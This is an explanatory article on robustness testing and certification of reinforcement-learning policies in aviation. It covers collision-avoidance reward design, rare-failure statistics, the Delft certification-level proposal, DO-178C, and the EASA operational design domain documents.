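# Robustness testing of reinforcement learning systems: the expected operating range and the worst case

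## How reinforcement learning systems are trained, and why testing them is hard

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Researchers have trained programs this way to drive simulated cars, keep simulated robots on their feet and steer aircraft away from each other. Robustness testing checks whether such a program still meets its requirements when conditions vary or something disturbs them. It matters most where a failure could injure people. Tests cover a finite number of situations, and the program will encounter others in use.

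### Two aircraft on course to meet

Suppose a program advises two aircraft on how to avoid each other. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe this problem in RL terms. The *state* is the set of values that describe the situation at one moment: the difference in altitude, the rate at which each aircraft climbs or descends, the advice already in force, and the seconds left until the two are too close horizontally. All possible states together make up the *state space*. At each moment the program selects an *action*, which in the simplest version is "climb", "descend" or no advice. It then receives a *reward*, which here consists of a large penalty for a collision and small penalties for giving, strengthening or reversing advice. The small penalties are included because pilots lose trust in a system that alerts them unnecessarily. The resulting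 *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

A good policy can look wrong at any single moment. In Katz and colleagues' simplified example, the best policy gives no advice while the other aircraft is still some way off at nearly the same altitude, because that aircraft may still pass above or below. It also gives no advice in the last seconds before some collisions, when neither climbing nor descending would help. A tester therefore has to look at a whole *episode*, which is one run from a starting state to an end, in this case one encounter between two aircraft.

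Training takes far too many episodes to fly with real aircraft, so the episodes are run in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the aircraft move. In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the other aircraft approach at angles distributed as they were in a million randomly generated encounters, and an episode ends when the controlled aircraft reaches its destination or time runs out.

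Cone, Owen and colleagues trained a fuller version at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and described it in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). Their policy is a neural network with 25 inputs and nine possible outputs, which combine climb, descend or neither with left, right or neither. A near mid-air collision (less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally) carries a penalty of 1 point. Alerts and reversals carry smaller penalties. A fourth penalty, for ending an alert, prevents the policy from avoiding the reversal penalty by stopping one alert and starting the opposite one a moment later.

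Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe training as a balance between exploitation, where the algorithm takes the action with the best expected reward, and exploration, where it deliberately tries another. Testing before approval makes sense only once training has stopped and the policy is frozen, so that it gives the same action for the same input. Any further round of learning can invalidate the earlier checks.

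In 50,000 simulated encounters, 0.24% ended in a near-collision under the tuned RL policy, compared with 0.098% under ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose policy comes from a precomputed table rather than RL. Neither number estimates the rate in real airspace, because the team had filled half the set with dangerous encounters. They had also tuned the RL policy on those same encounters, so its result is, if anything, better than it would be on new ones.

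Repeating the same training can produce a policy that behaves very differently, so a test result for one trained network does not carry over to another trained the same way. With one group of penalty settings, Cone and colleagues trained three networks identically and got policies that alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. They discarded those settings, and the ones they kept produced alert rates of 27%, 22% and 19%.

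### Small errors lead into unfamiliar states

In many uses of machine learning, the next input does not depend on the last output. A program that misreads one X-ray still gets the same next X-ray. A policy's actions, however, affect which states come next. If its advice to climb comes a second late, the aircraft will be in a different position when the policy chooses its next action. If training seldom covered that position, the next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this drift in programs that learn by copying an expert, where small deviations compound until recovery becomes difficult.

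RL should suffer less from this, because an RL policy trains on the states its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes. But as a policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so it trains on an increasingly narrow set of successful runs. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how narrow this set becomes. They trained 160 policies to control simulated walking robots, ten for each combination of four robots and four training algorithms. Then they had one policy start a run and another take over partway through. They took the handover states only from high-scoring runs, so a capable policy could certainly continue from them.

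Policies trained to control the humanoid robot with PPO, a common algorithm, failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests, but 81.6% of the time when they started from states that other PPO policies had reached. With a second algorithm, SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38%. Lan and colleagues observed that each policy held the robot's upper body in its own posture and could not always return to it from another policy's posture.

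The four-legged robot hardly showed the problem. Most of its failure rates after a handover stayed below 5%, and the highest was 10%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how easily the system tips over. The experiment does not show how often a policy would reach the states that follow a handover on its own. It does show that ordinary tests give almost no information about those states, because they start every run from nearly the same position. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes states on the policy's own path, states off that path, and states that could not have arisen in training.

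### Tests reach points in a continuous space

Altitude, speed and time vary continuously, so no table can hold an entry for every state. A neural network generalises instead, computing an action for any state, including states far from any in its training. No number of test runs can cover all these states. Dividing each of the 25 inputs to Cone and colleagues' network into only ten steps gives 10^25 combinations, which would take about 300 million years to test at a billion tests a second. Many of these combinations can never occur, but nobody has a list of the ones that can, which limits how much testers can narrow the search.

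Testers therefore rely on the assumption that similar inputs produce similar outputs. Van Wesel and Goodloe list it among the usual assumptions of machine learning and warn that it does not always hold. It has to fail somewhere in the aircraft example, because the state space has a boundary where the advice flips from "climb" to "descend", and two almost identical states on either side of it get opposite advice.

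It is at least possible to measure how thinly the tests lie. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe several such measures of coverage. One of them, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the space without touching a single test point:

dispersion = max over x of ( min over i of d(x, xᵢ) )

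where the xᵢ are the tests and d is a chosen measure of distance. A small radius means that no point is far from a test. It does not mean that the policy behaves well inside the ball, and the number changes with the choice of d.

### Rare failures cost little in training

Training raises the expected reward, which is the average over episodes, so a disaster that almost never happens barely affects it. In Cone and colleagues' final settings, for example, the penalty is 1 point for a near-collision and 0.0007 points for each time step of alerting. Suppose a flaw causes one near-collision in 10,000 encounters, and one extra step of alerting in every encounter would prevent it. Ignoring the discount that training applies to later rewards, the flaw carries an average penalty of 0.0001 points per encounter and the fix carries 0.0007, so the flawed policy has the higher expected reward.

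Engineers can make dangerous situations more common in training than they are in real life. In a large set of encounters modelled on real radar data, only 544 of the first 50,000 would end in a near-collision if nobody acted. Cone and colleagues raised that share to about 40% for training. They suspect that this is why many of their networks became overcautious and alerted in every encounter. This method also works only for dangers that someone thought to include.

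A trained policy can still have failures so rare that ordinary testing is likely to miss them. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a policy at DeepMind to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picks episodes at random would need more than 300,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the training took. Most people test for much less time than they train, so they would have reported that this policy never falls.

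### How a good average hides a bad region

A hypothetical collision avoidance policy succeeds in 99% of episodes overall, but in only half of the 2% of episodes where the other aircraft is climbing steeply.

Out of 10,000 episodes, 200 involve a steep climb, and 100 of those fail. These account for the entire 1% of failures, so the policy never fails in the other 9,800 episodes. A tester who runs 100 random episodes should expect about two steep climbs and has a better than one in three chance of seeing no failures. In a region where steep climbs make up 30% of episodes, the same policy would succeed only 85% of the time.

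*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) describes a policy for allocating computing resources that was trained with PPO on one pattern of demand and then tested on others. It never violated its service targets when demand was steady, periodic or gradually rising, but it averaged 13.7 and 19.1 violations on two kinds of sudden surge. A policy trained with SAC did better on one of those surges, with 8.1 violations, but it kept more computing capacity running throughout.

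### Three questions for a robustness test

A tester needs to know more than a single success rate. It helps to separate three questions, because evidence that answers one is often useless for answering another.

**How often does the system fail in expected use?** This concerns the *expected operating range*, the conditions for which the developers declare the system fit and which they expect it to meet. (European aviation guidance has a more formal counterpart for the learned component, the operational design domain.) The quantity is a probability, which Corso and colleagues write as

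P_fail = E[ 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ]

Here x is a sequence of disturbances, such as the turns another aircraft makes; f(x) is the resulting run of states; ψ is the safety requirement; and the bracket equals 1 if the run breaks the requirement and 0 otherwise. The simplest estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of random runs. Its accuracy depends on the model that supplies the disturbances. Katz and colleagues describe a model based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, but even with such data, a simulator may miss part of what happens in real flight.

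To learn how badly a system can fail, the tester deliberately searches for failures. "Worst case" can mean either the situation most likely to make the system fail or the one in which a failure does the most harm. What the search finds depends on how it scores situations. If the score is the smallest distance between the aircraft, the search will find close passes, but it will not distinguish a glider from a full airliner. Finding a failure proves that the system can fail but does not show how often, and finding none raises confidence without proving that no failures exist.

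A system may encounter states nobody tested, either outside the expected operating range or in a gap within it. Random runs and deliberate searches don't cover every possible scenario, so, as Katz and colleagues point out, they give no guarantee. Formal methods can give one, under stated assumptions, by proving mathematically that a property holds in all cases. Corso and colleagues add that such proofs often become unmanageable for large systems.

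Random runs of the invented policy would show the 1% failure rate, and a search would find the steep climbs. Neither would show what happens when the other aircraft descends faster than in any test.

### Certificates and the severity of failure

In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) define a certificate as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. In aviation, the third party is an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration, and its type certificate permits installation on a specific type of aircraft. They found that no certification method for machine learning existed at the time. The established standards are based on the assumption that a programmer wrote the rules, but a trained system gets its rules from data.

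Those standards, DO-178C for airborne software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, share a principle that still applies: the worse the consequences of a malfunction, the stricter the criteria. In the collision example, aircraft normally keep 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 nautical miles horizontally. Losing that distance breaks a rule but usually harms no one. A near mid-air collision is far more serious, though fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision, which can kill everyone on both aircraft. Requiring the same level of proof that a system avoids all three events would either waste effort on lost separation or be dangerously lax about collisions.

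Uesato and colleagues give the rule of thumb that showing a failure rate below ε by random testing takes at least 1/ε episodes. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a car maker has to test for at least 100 million miles. A failure a thousand times as harmful has to be a thousand times as rare to carry the same expected harm, so it needs a thousand times as many random tests. Regulators have to decide which systems warrant that much testing. A proposal from Delft would do this for learned systems in air transport using four certification levels, from D, the least demanding, to A, the most demanding.

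## The Delft proposal: what tests must cover at each certification level

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, proposes what evidence a company should give an aviation authority before using an RL system in air transport. The framework is a research proposal, not a rule in force. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote it because existing guidance left out RL. In 2023, the European regulator's guidance on machine learning covered only supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. They did not try the framework on a real system, but planned to do so next with RL applications in the last stage of development, to find out which requirements applicants struggle to meet.

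### How a system gets its level

The certification level depends on how safety-critical and how autonomous the system is. Software that steers an aircraft or keeps aircraft apart gets the highest mark for criticality, while software that assigns crews or sets fares gets a lower one. A decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, while an autonomous system acts on its own. In taxiing, for example, an RL system can predict how long an aircraft will take to reach the runway, or it can direct the aircraft there itself. An application's name is a poor guide to its autonomy. The overview in the Delft paper gives "autonomous air traffic control" the top mark for criticality but only the decision-support mark for autonomy.

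The applicant considers the worst foreseeable situation and finds its consequences on a severity scale, which Ribeiro and colleagues took from the safety manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization:

- **Level A, catastrophic:** safe operation or control cannot continue, and many people could die.
- **Level B, hazardous:** safe operation or control cannot continue, and people could die.
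- **Level C, major:** operations become less efficient, or people suffer discomfort or a few injuries.
- **Level D, minor:** safety margins shrink, but a human operator or controller can make up for it.

The definitions of Levels A and B differ only in the word "many", which the proposal does not quantify. An applicant in doubt must choose the higher level. Only the definition of Level D mentions a human operator, so an unsupervised system cannot be Level D if a fault would reduce safety margins.

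Requirements accumulate from Level D up to Level A, so an applicant at Level C must meet the requirements for D and C, and an applicant at Level A must meet all four sets.

### The hazard table, from D to A

One table in the proposal deals with hazards and risks, and it contains most of what Ribeiro and colleagues write about robustness tests.

At Level D, the applicant declares that the system is robust and that the tests covered a fair number of cases. The table does not specify who chooses the cases or how many the system must pass.

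At Level C, the applicant must run extensive robustness tests that cover the expected range of operations. The applicant must define that range in advance by specifying the scenarios and actions for which the system will be responsible. If nobody can list the possible states, the applicant instead defines the range within which the system responds safely. This improves on the "fair number of cases" required at Level D, where a collision avoidance policy that fails in half of all steep climbs could pass if the cases included no steep climbs. Level C tests must include steep climbs if they fall within the declared range.

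The Level B entry repeats the Level C sentence word for word and adds safeguards against rare events. So the two levels require the same test coverage, even though a failure at Level C might injure a few people and a failure at Level B might kill. Running more tests drawn from the expected range would not help much at Level B, because they seldom include rare events. But safeguards can fail too, and none of the tables requires the applicant to test them.

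At Level A, the tests must cover "all ranges of operation and worst-case scenarios". Safeguards must predict future hazards and catch any state or action outside the tested range. "All ranges" presumably extends beyond the expected range, since otherwise the phrase would add nothing to the Level C requirement. Ribeiro and colleagues do not define "worst-case" either, but they want the applicant to state how much harm the system could do and how likely each hazard is, and to simulate hazards and rare events before deployment. A cautious applicant would therefore search for both kinds of worst case, the most likely failures and the most harmful ones.

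The table doesn't specify how many tests count as "extensive" at any level. An applicant could run 10,000 simulated encounters or 10 million and call either extensive, but the smaller number can miss rare failures. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It would have about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a fall, but would fall about 90 times in 10 million. The table also lacks a pass mark. An authority would have to set a tolerable failure rate for each level before anyone could work out how many tests are enough.

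### What the other tables require of testing

The extra testing that one would expect at Level B is mostly in the other tables.

The table on the training environment adds tests of disturbances. At Level D, the applicant declares that the simulator fairly represents real operations, and at Level C the applicant must prove a good degree of similarity. At Level B, the applicant must also identify and test the main sources of uncertainty and disturbance, such as wind. At Level A, the tests must cover every possible range of these disturbances, and the policy must train either in real operations under safe conditions or in a high-fidelity simulator.

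Another table covers the *agent*, here meaning the aircraft or other machine that the policy controls. A policy adapts during training to an aircraft that always responds equally fast and performs equally well, but a worn engine or a slow radio link changes how the aircraft behaves. At Level C, example cases must show that the simulated aircraft resembles the real one, and at Level A the policy must train on data from the real aircraft.

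The table on actions distinguishes checking single states from checking sequences. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of an automatic gearbox. A tester can check the rule "never shift down in first gear" by looking up the chosen action in every first-gear state. To check that the engine never exceeds 6,000 revolutions per minute, the tester also needs a model of how the car responds to each shift. If that model came from training, the check is only as good as the match between training and real driving.

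The Delft proposal requires the applicant to check single states at Level D and adds sequences at Level C. At both levels, the check covers the most common states and must show that the policy takes no forbidden action. At Level B, it must also show that the policy never passes through a temporarily bad state on the way to a good one. A policy might, for example, briefly turn two aircraft towards each other to make room for a third. The Level B check still covers only the most common states, although a policy is more likely to make such a move in an unusual situation. Only Level A drops the restriction to the most common states. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that blocking bad states during training makes the policy explore less and may leave it worse.

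After an update, a Level D applicant only has to declare that existing functions still work, while a Level C applicant must repeat the extensive tests. Level B requires a new certification after retraining, and Level A requires one after any change. These strict rules make sense for neural networks, given how differently Cone and colleagues' identically trained networks behaved.

The one exception at Level B is that an applicant who trains the policy further for new situations can certify the extension separately by showing that the old behaviour has not changed. This is hard to show for a neural network, because changing its weights can alter its output anywhere in the state space. The applicant would have to compare the old and new policies across the whole certified range, not just test the new situations.

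### How the existing software standard treats abnormal inputs

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already sets rules for what tests must cover. It assigns each program a *software level* from A to E according to the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E has no objectives (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). The Delft proposal uses similar letters, but its scale is separate.

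DO-178C distinguishes *normal-range* test cases, which check that a program meets its requirements when its inputs are valid, from *robustness* test cases, which check how it handles abnormal inputs and conditions. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) counts four items of guidance on normal-range cases and six on robustness cases. The standard's robustness items include invalid values, start-up under abnormal conditions, failures in the incoming data, and loops that run too many times. For a program that keeps aircraft apart, a normal-range case might be two aircraft crossing at right angles at 450 knots, while a robustness case might be a radar track that freezes, a negative speed, or a restart halfway through an encounter.

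Robustness tests are required even for software of fairly low criticality. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists the objectives for each software level. At levels A to D, the program must be robust against its high-level requirements, which describe what it should do. At levels A to C, it must also be robust against its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from.

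Ribeiro and colleagues use "robustness" differently. Their tests for Levels B and C cover the *expected* range, so many of them would count as normal-range tests under DO-178C. Taken alone, the Delft hazard table would let a system that could kill people pass with fewer tests of abnormal inputs than DO-178C requires for Level D software. Ribeiro and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they expect applicants to submit the usual software test cases and results as well. Elsewhere in the paper, they also call for checks on states outside the expected range, but they don't tie these checks to a level, and an applicant who followed only the hazard table could miss them.

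Engineers following DO-178C also measure which parts of the code ran during testing, because a part that never ran may contain untested behaviour. This check works poorly for a neural network, which performs much the same arithmetic whatever the input. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code.

They nevertheless conclude that a neural network can meet every objective for Level D software, provided that it was trained by supervised learning and doesn't change in use. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, which are assessed only from Level C upwards. At those levels, the difficulty is that nobody can trace the network's weights back to a stated purpose. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) addresses Level C for a network that recognises airport signs. It relies on tests of the network to verify the low-level requirements,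 so engineers also have to verify that the test cases are correct.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) instead proposes keeping the existing standards for conventional components and replacing the long list of objectives for the learned component with three general properties. The specified behaviour must be what people want, the system must behave as specified under foreseeable operating conditions, and anything in the learned component beyond the specification must do no unacceptable harm. An applicant would still have to say which conditions are foreseeable and how many tests are enough, questions the Delft proposal also leaves open.

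### What counts as a tested state

The most demanding testing rule is in the Delft table on algorithms, which treats two families of RL methods differently at Levels A and B.

*Tabular* methods store a separate entry for every state, so the applicant must analyse all the states. Van Wesel and Goodloe's gearbox example rounds vehicle speed down to a whole number of metres per second and engine speed down to a multiple of 500 rpm. With vehicle speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, engine speeds from 1,000 to 6,000 rpm and five gears, there are 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states, which a computer can check almost instantly.

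Even a complete check of the table can miss a failure, because the outcome can vary within one rounded state. For example, engine speeds of 4,050 and 4,400 rpm both round down to 4,000 rpm, so the policy treats them identically. If a downshift multiplies engine speed by 1.4, the engine reaches 5,670 rpm from the first speed, which is safe, but 6,160 rpm from the second, which is too fast.

*Approximate* methods, which include neural networks, compute an action for any state. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that nobody can fully analyse the resulting policy, so they would limit its use at Levels A and B to "previously tested state/action combinations". Their environment table, however, requires a full analysis of all states and actions at Level B and makes no exception for neural networks. An authority would have to resolve this contradiction before applying either table.

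Taken literally, the limit on use would effectively ban neural networks. If a test covered an altitude difference of 1,000 feet, a difference of 1,000.1 feet would still be an untested state. Real encounters would almost never match a test exactly, so the policy could hardly ever act.

Dividing the state space into cells is the obvious remedy. Two aircraft in conflict need at least seven variables: the horizontal distance between them, the bearing from one to the other, the difference in heading, the two speeds, the difference in altitude, and the difference in vertical speed. Cutting each variable into 20 bins gives

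20⁷ = 1,280,000,000 cells.

At 1,000 simulated encounters a second, one test per cell would take about 15 days, which is feasible. But the cells are coarse. If the distance runs from 0 to 40 nautical miles, each bin is 2 miles wide, and the bin from 4 to 6 miles includes both aircraft that have already lost the required 5 miles of separation and aircraft that have not. Halving the width of every bin multiplies the number of cells by 2⁷, or 128. A third aircraft adds six variables, which brings the total at the original bin width to 20¹³, or about 82 million billion cells. Testing them at the same speed would take 2.6 million years.

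Testers of ordinary software face the same problem, and they solve it by sorting inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups that the program should treat alike, and testing one value from each. This works because a programmer usually wrote one rule for the whole group. A neural network has no such rule, so the applicant needs another reason to conclude that the result of one test applies to nearby inputs.

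**Tested regions.** The applicant could declare regions of the state space, fill them with tests, and let the policy act only inside them. One large box around all the tests would not be enough. *Finding a boundary between valid and invalid regions of the input space* (2018) notes that typical test cases usually cover only a small part of the space, and shows how valid inputs can fall into separate regions with invalid ones in between. It also describes how to find a boundary by starting from a valid input, changing it step by step until it becomes invalid, and keeping the pair of tests on either side.

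The system must also recognise during operation when it leaves a tested region. Van Wesel and Goodloe call the similar task of checking whether an input appeared in the training data "tricky". Recognising untested cells is easy enough with two aircraft and 1.28 billion cells, because a record of which cells the tests visited takes one bit per cell, or 160 megabytes in total. With three aircraft, the same record would take about 10 million gigabytes.

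**Tolerances.** A state could also count as tested if it is close enough to a real test, say within half a mile and 100 feet. This avoids the arbitrary edges of a grid, where two nearly identical states can fall into different cells. But someone has to choose the tolerances, and wide ones make almost any test series look complete.

**Smoothness.** A tolerance is easier to defend if the outcome changes only gradually from one state to the next. Van Wesel and Goodloe define a smooth function as one that has derivatives of all orders everywhere. That rules out sudden jumps, but a smooth function can still be very steep, so a tester also needs a limit on how steep it gets. Let s(x) be the smallest distance between the two aircraft during an encounter that starts in state x, and suppose that for some number L

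|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all pairs of starting states, where d measures how far apart they are. If a test from state xᵢ ends with a smallest distance of s(xᵢ), then every start within

rᵢ = (s(xᵢ) − 5) / L

of it also keeps the aircraft at least 5 miles apart. With L = 2, a test in which the aircraft pass at 8 miles covers a radius of 1.5, while one in which they pass at 5.1 miles covers only 0.05. Tests therefore need to be densest where the aircraft only just stay far enough apart.

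There may be no finite L, because two nearly identical starts on either side of a boundary where the advice flips can end very differently. Even if one exists, tests cannot establish it, because the steepest change might lie between two tests. That requires a mathematical proof about the policy and the model of the aircraft.

The most workable version of the rule combines all three ideas. The applicant declares tested regions and tolerances, which an authority can check and a monitor can enforce, and uses smoothness, where it holds, to justify the tolerances. For policies with many inputs, though, the tested regions would cover so little of the state space that the policy would often have to hand over control.

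### One conflict-resolution tool at two levels

A hypothetical tool detects when two aircraft are about to come too close and picks a turn of up to 30 degrees to keep them apart. Because it runs on the ground, its conventional software might come under DO-278A rather than DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon describe DO-278A as a very similar standard for certain ground-based systems, which operate under different regulations.

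In its first version, the tool shows a suggested turn on a controller's screen, and the controller decides whether to pass it on to the pilot. The level depends heavily on how much time the controller has. If suggestions appear ten minutes ahead, the controller can study both tracks and reject a bad one, so a fault will probably cause no more than a detour or a delay. That points to Level D or C, and the rule about doubt makes it C. If suggestions appear 90 seconds ahead and the controller is handling 15 other aircraft, the controller may well pass on a bad one. The worst foreseeable outcome is then a mid-air collision, which makes the tool Level A.

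The second version of the tool sends instructions straight to the aircraft without a controller checking them. It belongs at Level A however early it acts. The table compares the test file for the ten-minute adviser with the file for the autonomous version, which must also include everything in the adviser's file.

| Part of the file | Adviser, Level C | Autonomous controller, Level A |
|---|---|---|
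| Range | Declared limits on traffic, speeds, altitudes and weather | Tested regions with tolerances, and proof that the tool does not act outside them |
| Simulator | Comparison with recorded flights | High-fidelity simulator or safe real operations, with data from the real aircraft types |
| Disturbances | Those within the expected range | All possible ranges of wind, radar error, radio delay and slow or missing pilot response |
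| Actions | Single states and sequences for the most common conflicts | The same for all tested states, with no temporary loss of separation |
| Hazards | Extensive tests over the declared range | Tests over all ranges, plus searches for the likeliest and the most harmful failures |
| Safeguards | None required | Tests of missed dangers, false alarms and the handover to a controller |
| After a change | Repeat of the extensive tests | New certification |

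Some of these entries go beyond the Delft tables. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues do not mention tolerances, and they require safeguards but not tests of them.

The adviser's file still lacks a test of whether controllers catch the tool's mistakes. The tool qualifies for Level C only because a controller can catch them, yet the Delft tables don't require this test. The applicant could mix bad suggestions with good ones in a simulated shift and count how many of the bad ones controllers reject. If tired or busy controllers accept many of them, the tool belongs at a higher level, even if the policy did well in its own tests.

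## European aviation rules: how the expected operating range is written down

Both versions of the conflict-resolution tool start from a declared range, but the Delft proposal gives no format for declaring one. A vague range makes every later test easier to pass. If an applicant declares "normal en-route traffic", it is unclear whether the tests should include a climb of 5,000 feet per minute, and the applicant can decide after seeing the results.

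The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants something more exact. Its series of Concept Papers sets out the evidence it expects to ask for before any binding rule exists. Issue 02, from 2024, covers machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. It introduces *learning assurance*, developers' planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that the learned component performs well enough, handles data it was not trained on and is robust.

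The declared range is central to this scheme because nobody can trace a neural network's weights back to a requirement. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the newest Concept Paper, EASA treats the range as a "proxy" for that tracing. Instead of showing which rule produced an output, the applicant shows only that the output arose under conditions the system was built for. This is a much weaker assurance, since a system can give bad advice well inside its range. The range determines where to test, but the remaining assurance has to come from the test results.

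### From a description of use to a table of parameters

EASA specifies which documents it wants and leaves their format to the applicant. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) places three of these documents at the centre of learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write them that was developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

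The applicant begins with a *concept of operations* (ConOps), which describes the system from its users' point of view. It states who the users are, what they want to achieve, and which tasks they and the AI each perform. It also includes step-by-step scenarios that a reader without technical training can follow. Some of these must show the system outside the conditions it was designed for, so that users know what happens in those cases.

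The *operational domain* (OD) turns the ConOps into a list of conditions under which the whole system should work. Aviation engineers already record such conditions, but EASA considers the usual practice too informal for systems that learn. The *operational design domain* (ODD) covers only the learned component and goes into finer detail, because engineers use it to choose, collect and prepare the training data, and later to monitor the data that arrive in service. The applicant writes the ODD too, and has to trace its parameters back to the OD wherever a counterpart exists. (Car makers use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, which makes the two literatures easy to confuse.)

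Werner and colleagues write the OD as a table, adapted from an automotive standard. Its rows fall into three groups: scenery, meaning whatever stays fixed in space; the environment, such as weather and radio connections; and dynamic elements, which include other aircraft and the system's own aircraft. Each row lists an attribute with its values and unit, and is marked as included or excluded. If an excluded condition occurs, the crew must not use the system or must switch it off.

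If an attribute does not appear in the table, readers are to assume that it has no effect on the system. Werner and colleagues want developers to validate these assumptions, but the default is dangerous because the table looks the same whether developers forgot about icing or studied it and found it harmless. EASA suggests that subject-matter experts review the ODD to judge whether its parameters are correct and complete, but experts can miss an attribute for the same reason the developers did. Listing the attributes that developers considered and dismissed, with the reason for each, would help because reviewers could then dispute the reasons.

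After describing the OD and before writing the ODD, engineers do a *functional decomposition*, in which they split the system into functions and mark the ones that a learned component performs. The ODD starts from the OD attributes that matter to those functions. Werner and colleagues then add a fourth group of rows for influences from the rest of the system, such as sensor errors, and two columns. EASA requires the information in the first, which records how often the values of each attribute occur. The second is their own addition and lists the sensor or other component that supplies the value, so that engineers can work out which errors to expect from it.

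### One climb rate, from assumption to test

Werner and colleagues tried the method on PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large precomputed table of advice. They report that it gave a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts. The example below uses invented figures to apply their steps to the climb rate of the other aircraft in a similar system.

The ConOps describes a system that advises airline crews in cruise. In one scenario, a business jet climbs through the airliner's altitude, the display shows "descend", and the pilot follows the advice. This scenario assumes that no aircraft in this airspace climbs or descends at more than 6,000 feet per minute. In another scenario, a military jet exceeds that limit, climbing at 15,000 feet per minute. The display shows that no advice is available, and the crew rely on the controller.

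The assumption becomes a row under dynamic elements in the OD. The row lists the other aircraft's vertical rate as included, with a range of −6,000 to 6,000 feet per minute.

The functional decomposition then separates three functions. A conventional tracker estimates the other aircraft's vertical rate from its altitude reports, a learned policy selects the advice, and a conventional display shows it. The policy therefore receives only an estimate of the vertical rate, which in this example can be wrong by up to 500 feet per minute in either direction. An aircraft climbing at 6,000 feet per minute may appear to climb at 6,500, and the policy has to handle that value even though no aircraft climbs that fast.

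| Document | Attribute | Range (feet per minute) | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OD | True vertical rate of the other aircraft | −6,000 to 6,000 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| ODD | Estimated vertical rate | −6,500 to 6,500 | 84% within ±1,000; 12% between 1,000 and 4,000 up or down; 2% climbing faster; 2% descending faster | Tracker |
| ODD | Error in the estimate | −500 to 500 | Bell-shaped around zero | Tracker, measured against recorded flights |

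The ODD is now wider than the OD on this parameter. Werner and colleagues expect this. A first draft of the ODD takes its ranges from the OD and so lies inside it, but refinement can extend the ODD beyond the OD.

The ODD rows require the test encounters to span estimated rates from −6,500 to 6,500 feet per minute and include errors of 500 in both directions. To estimate how often the system fails in expected use, the tester has to select encounters in the proportions given in the distribution column. A set of 10,000 encounters would then contain enough steep climbs to expose the hypothetical policy that fails in half of them. The tester has to count any extra steep climbs separately, or they will distort the overall failure rate. A last group of tests goes beyond the range to check that the display withdraws its advice when a military jet appears.

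Suppose radar records later show business jets climbing at 7,000 feet per minute, contrary to an assumption in the ConOps. An engineer can follow the links from that assumption to the OD row, the ODD rows, the training data and the tests, and see what to redo. Without those links, a test set might still contain the false assumption long after someone had corrected the manual.

### Rare values and rare combinations

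EASA classifies data by the ranges and distributions in the ODD. Nominal data have values that are common in use. An *edge case* has a rare value on one parameter, such as a climb at 5,500 feet per minute. A *corner case* has rare values on at least two parameters, such as the same climb with a tracker error of 480. An *outlier* lies outside the range of at least one parameter, like the military jet.

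Readers who know these terms from ordinary engineering may misread the definitions, because an edge case here can lie well inside a range. If most aircraft either cruise level or climb at about 2,000 feet per minute, a climb at 700 feet per minute could be rare enough to count as an edge case. Rare values are not necessarily dangerous, so a complete set of edge and corner cases is not a set of worst-case scenarios in either sense of the term. The definitions also do not specify how rare a value must be, so the applicant has to set a percentage before anyone can check the coverage.

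Tests must cover nominal data, edge cases and corner cases, since all lie inside the ODD and EASA asks for models that are robust in all foreseeable conditions. The policy does not have to give good advice on outliers, but the system has to recognise them and fall back safely, which needs separate tests. Some outliers are easy to foresee, and Werner and colleagues suggest using the safety assessment of the sensors to find regions of invalid or faulty input, then testing the learned component on such data.

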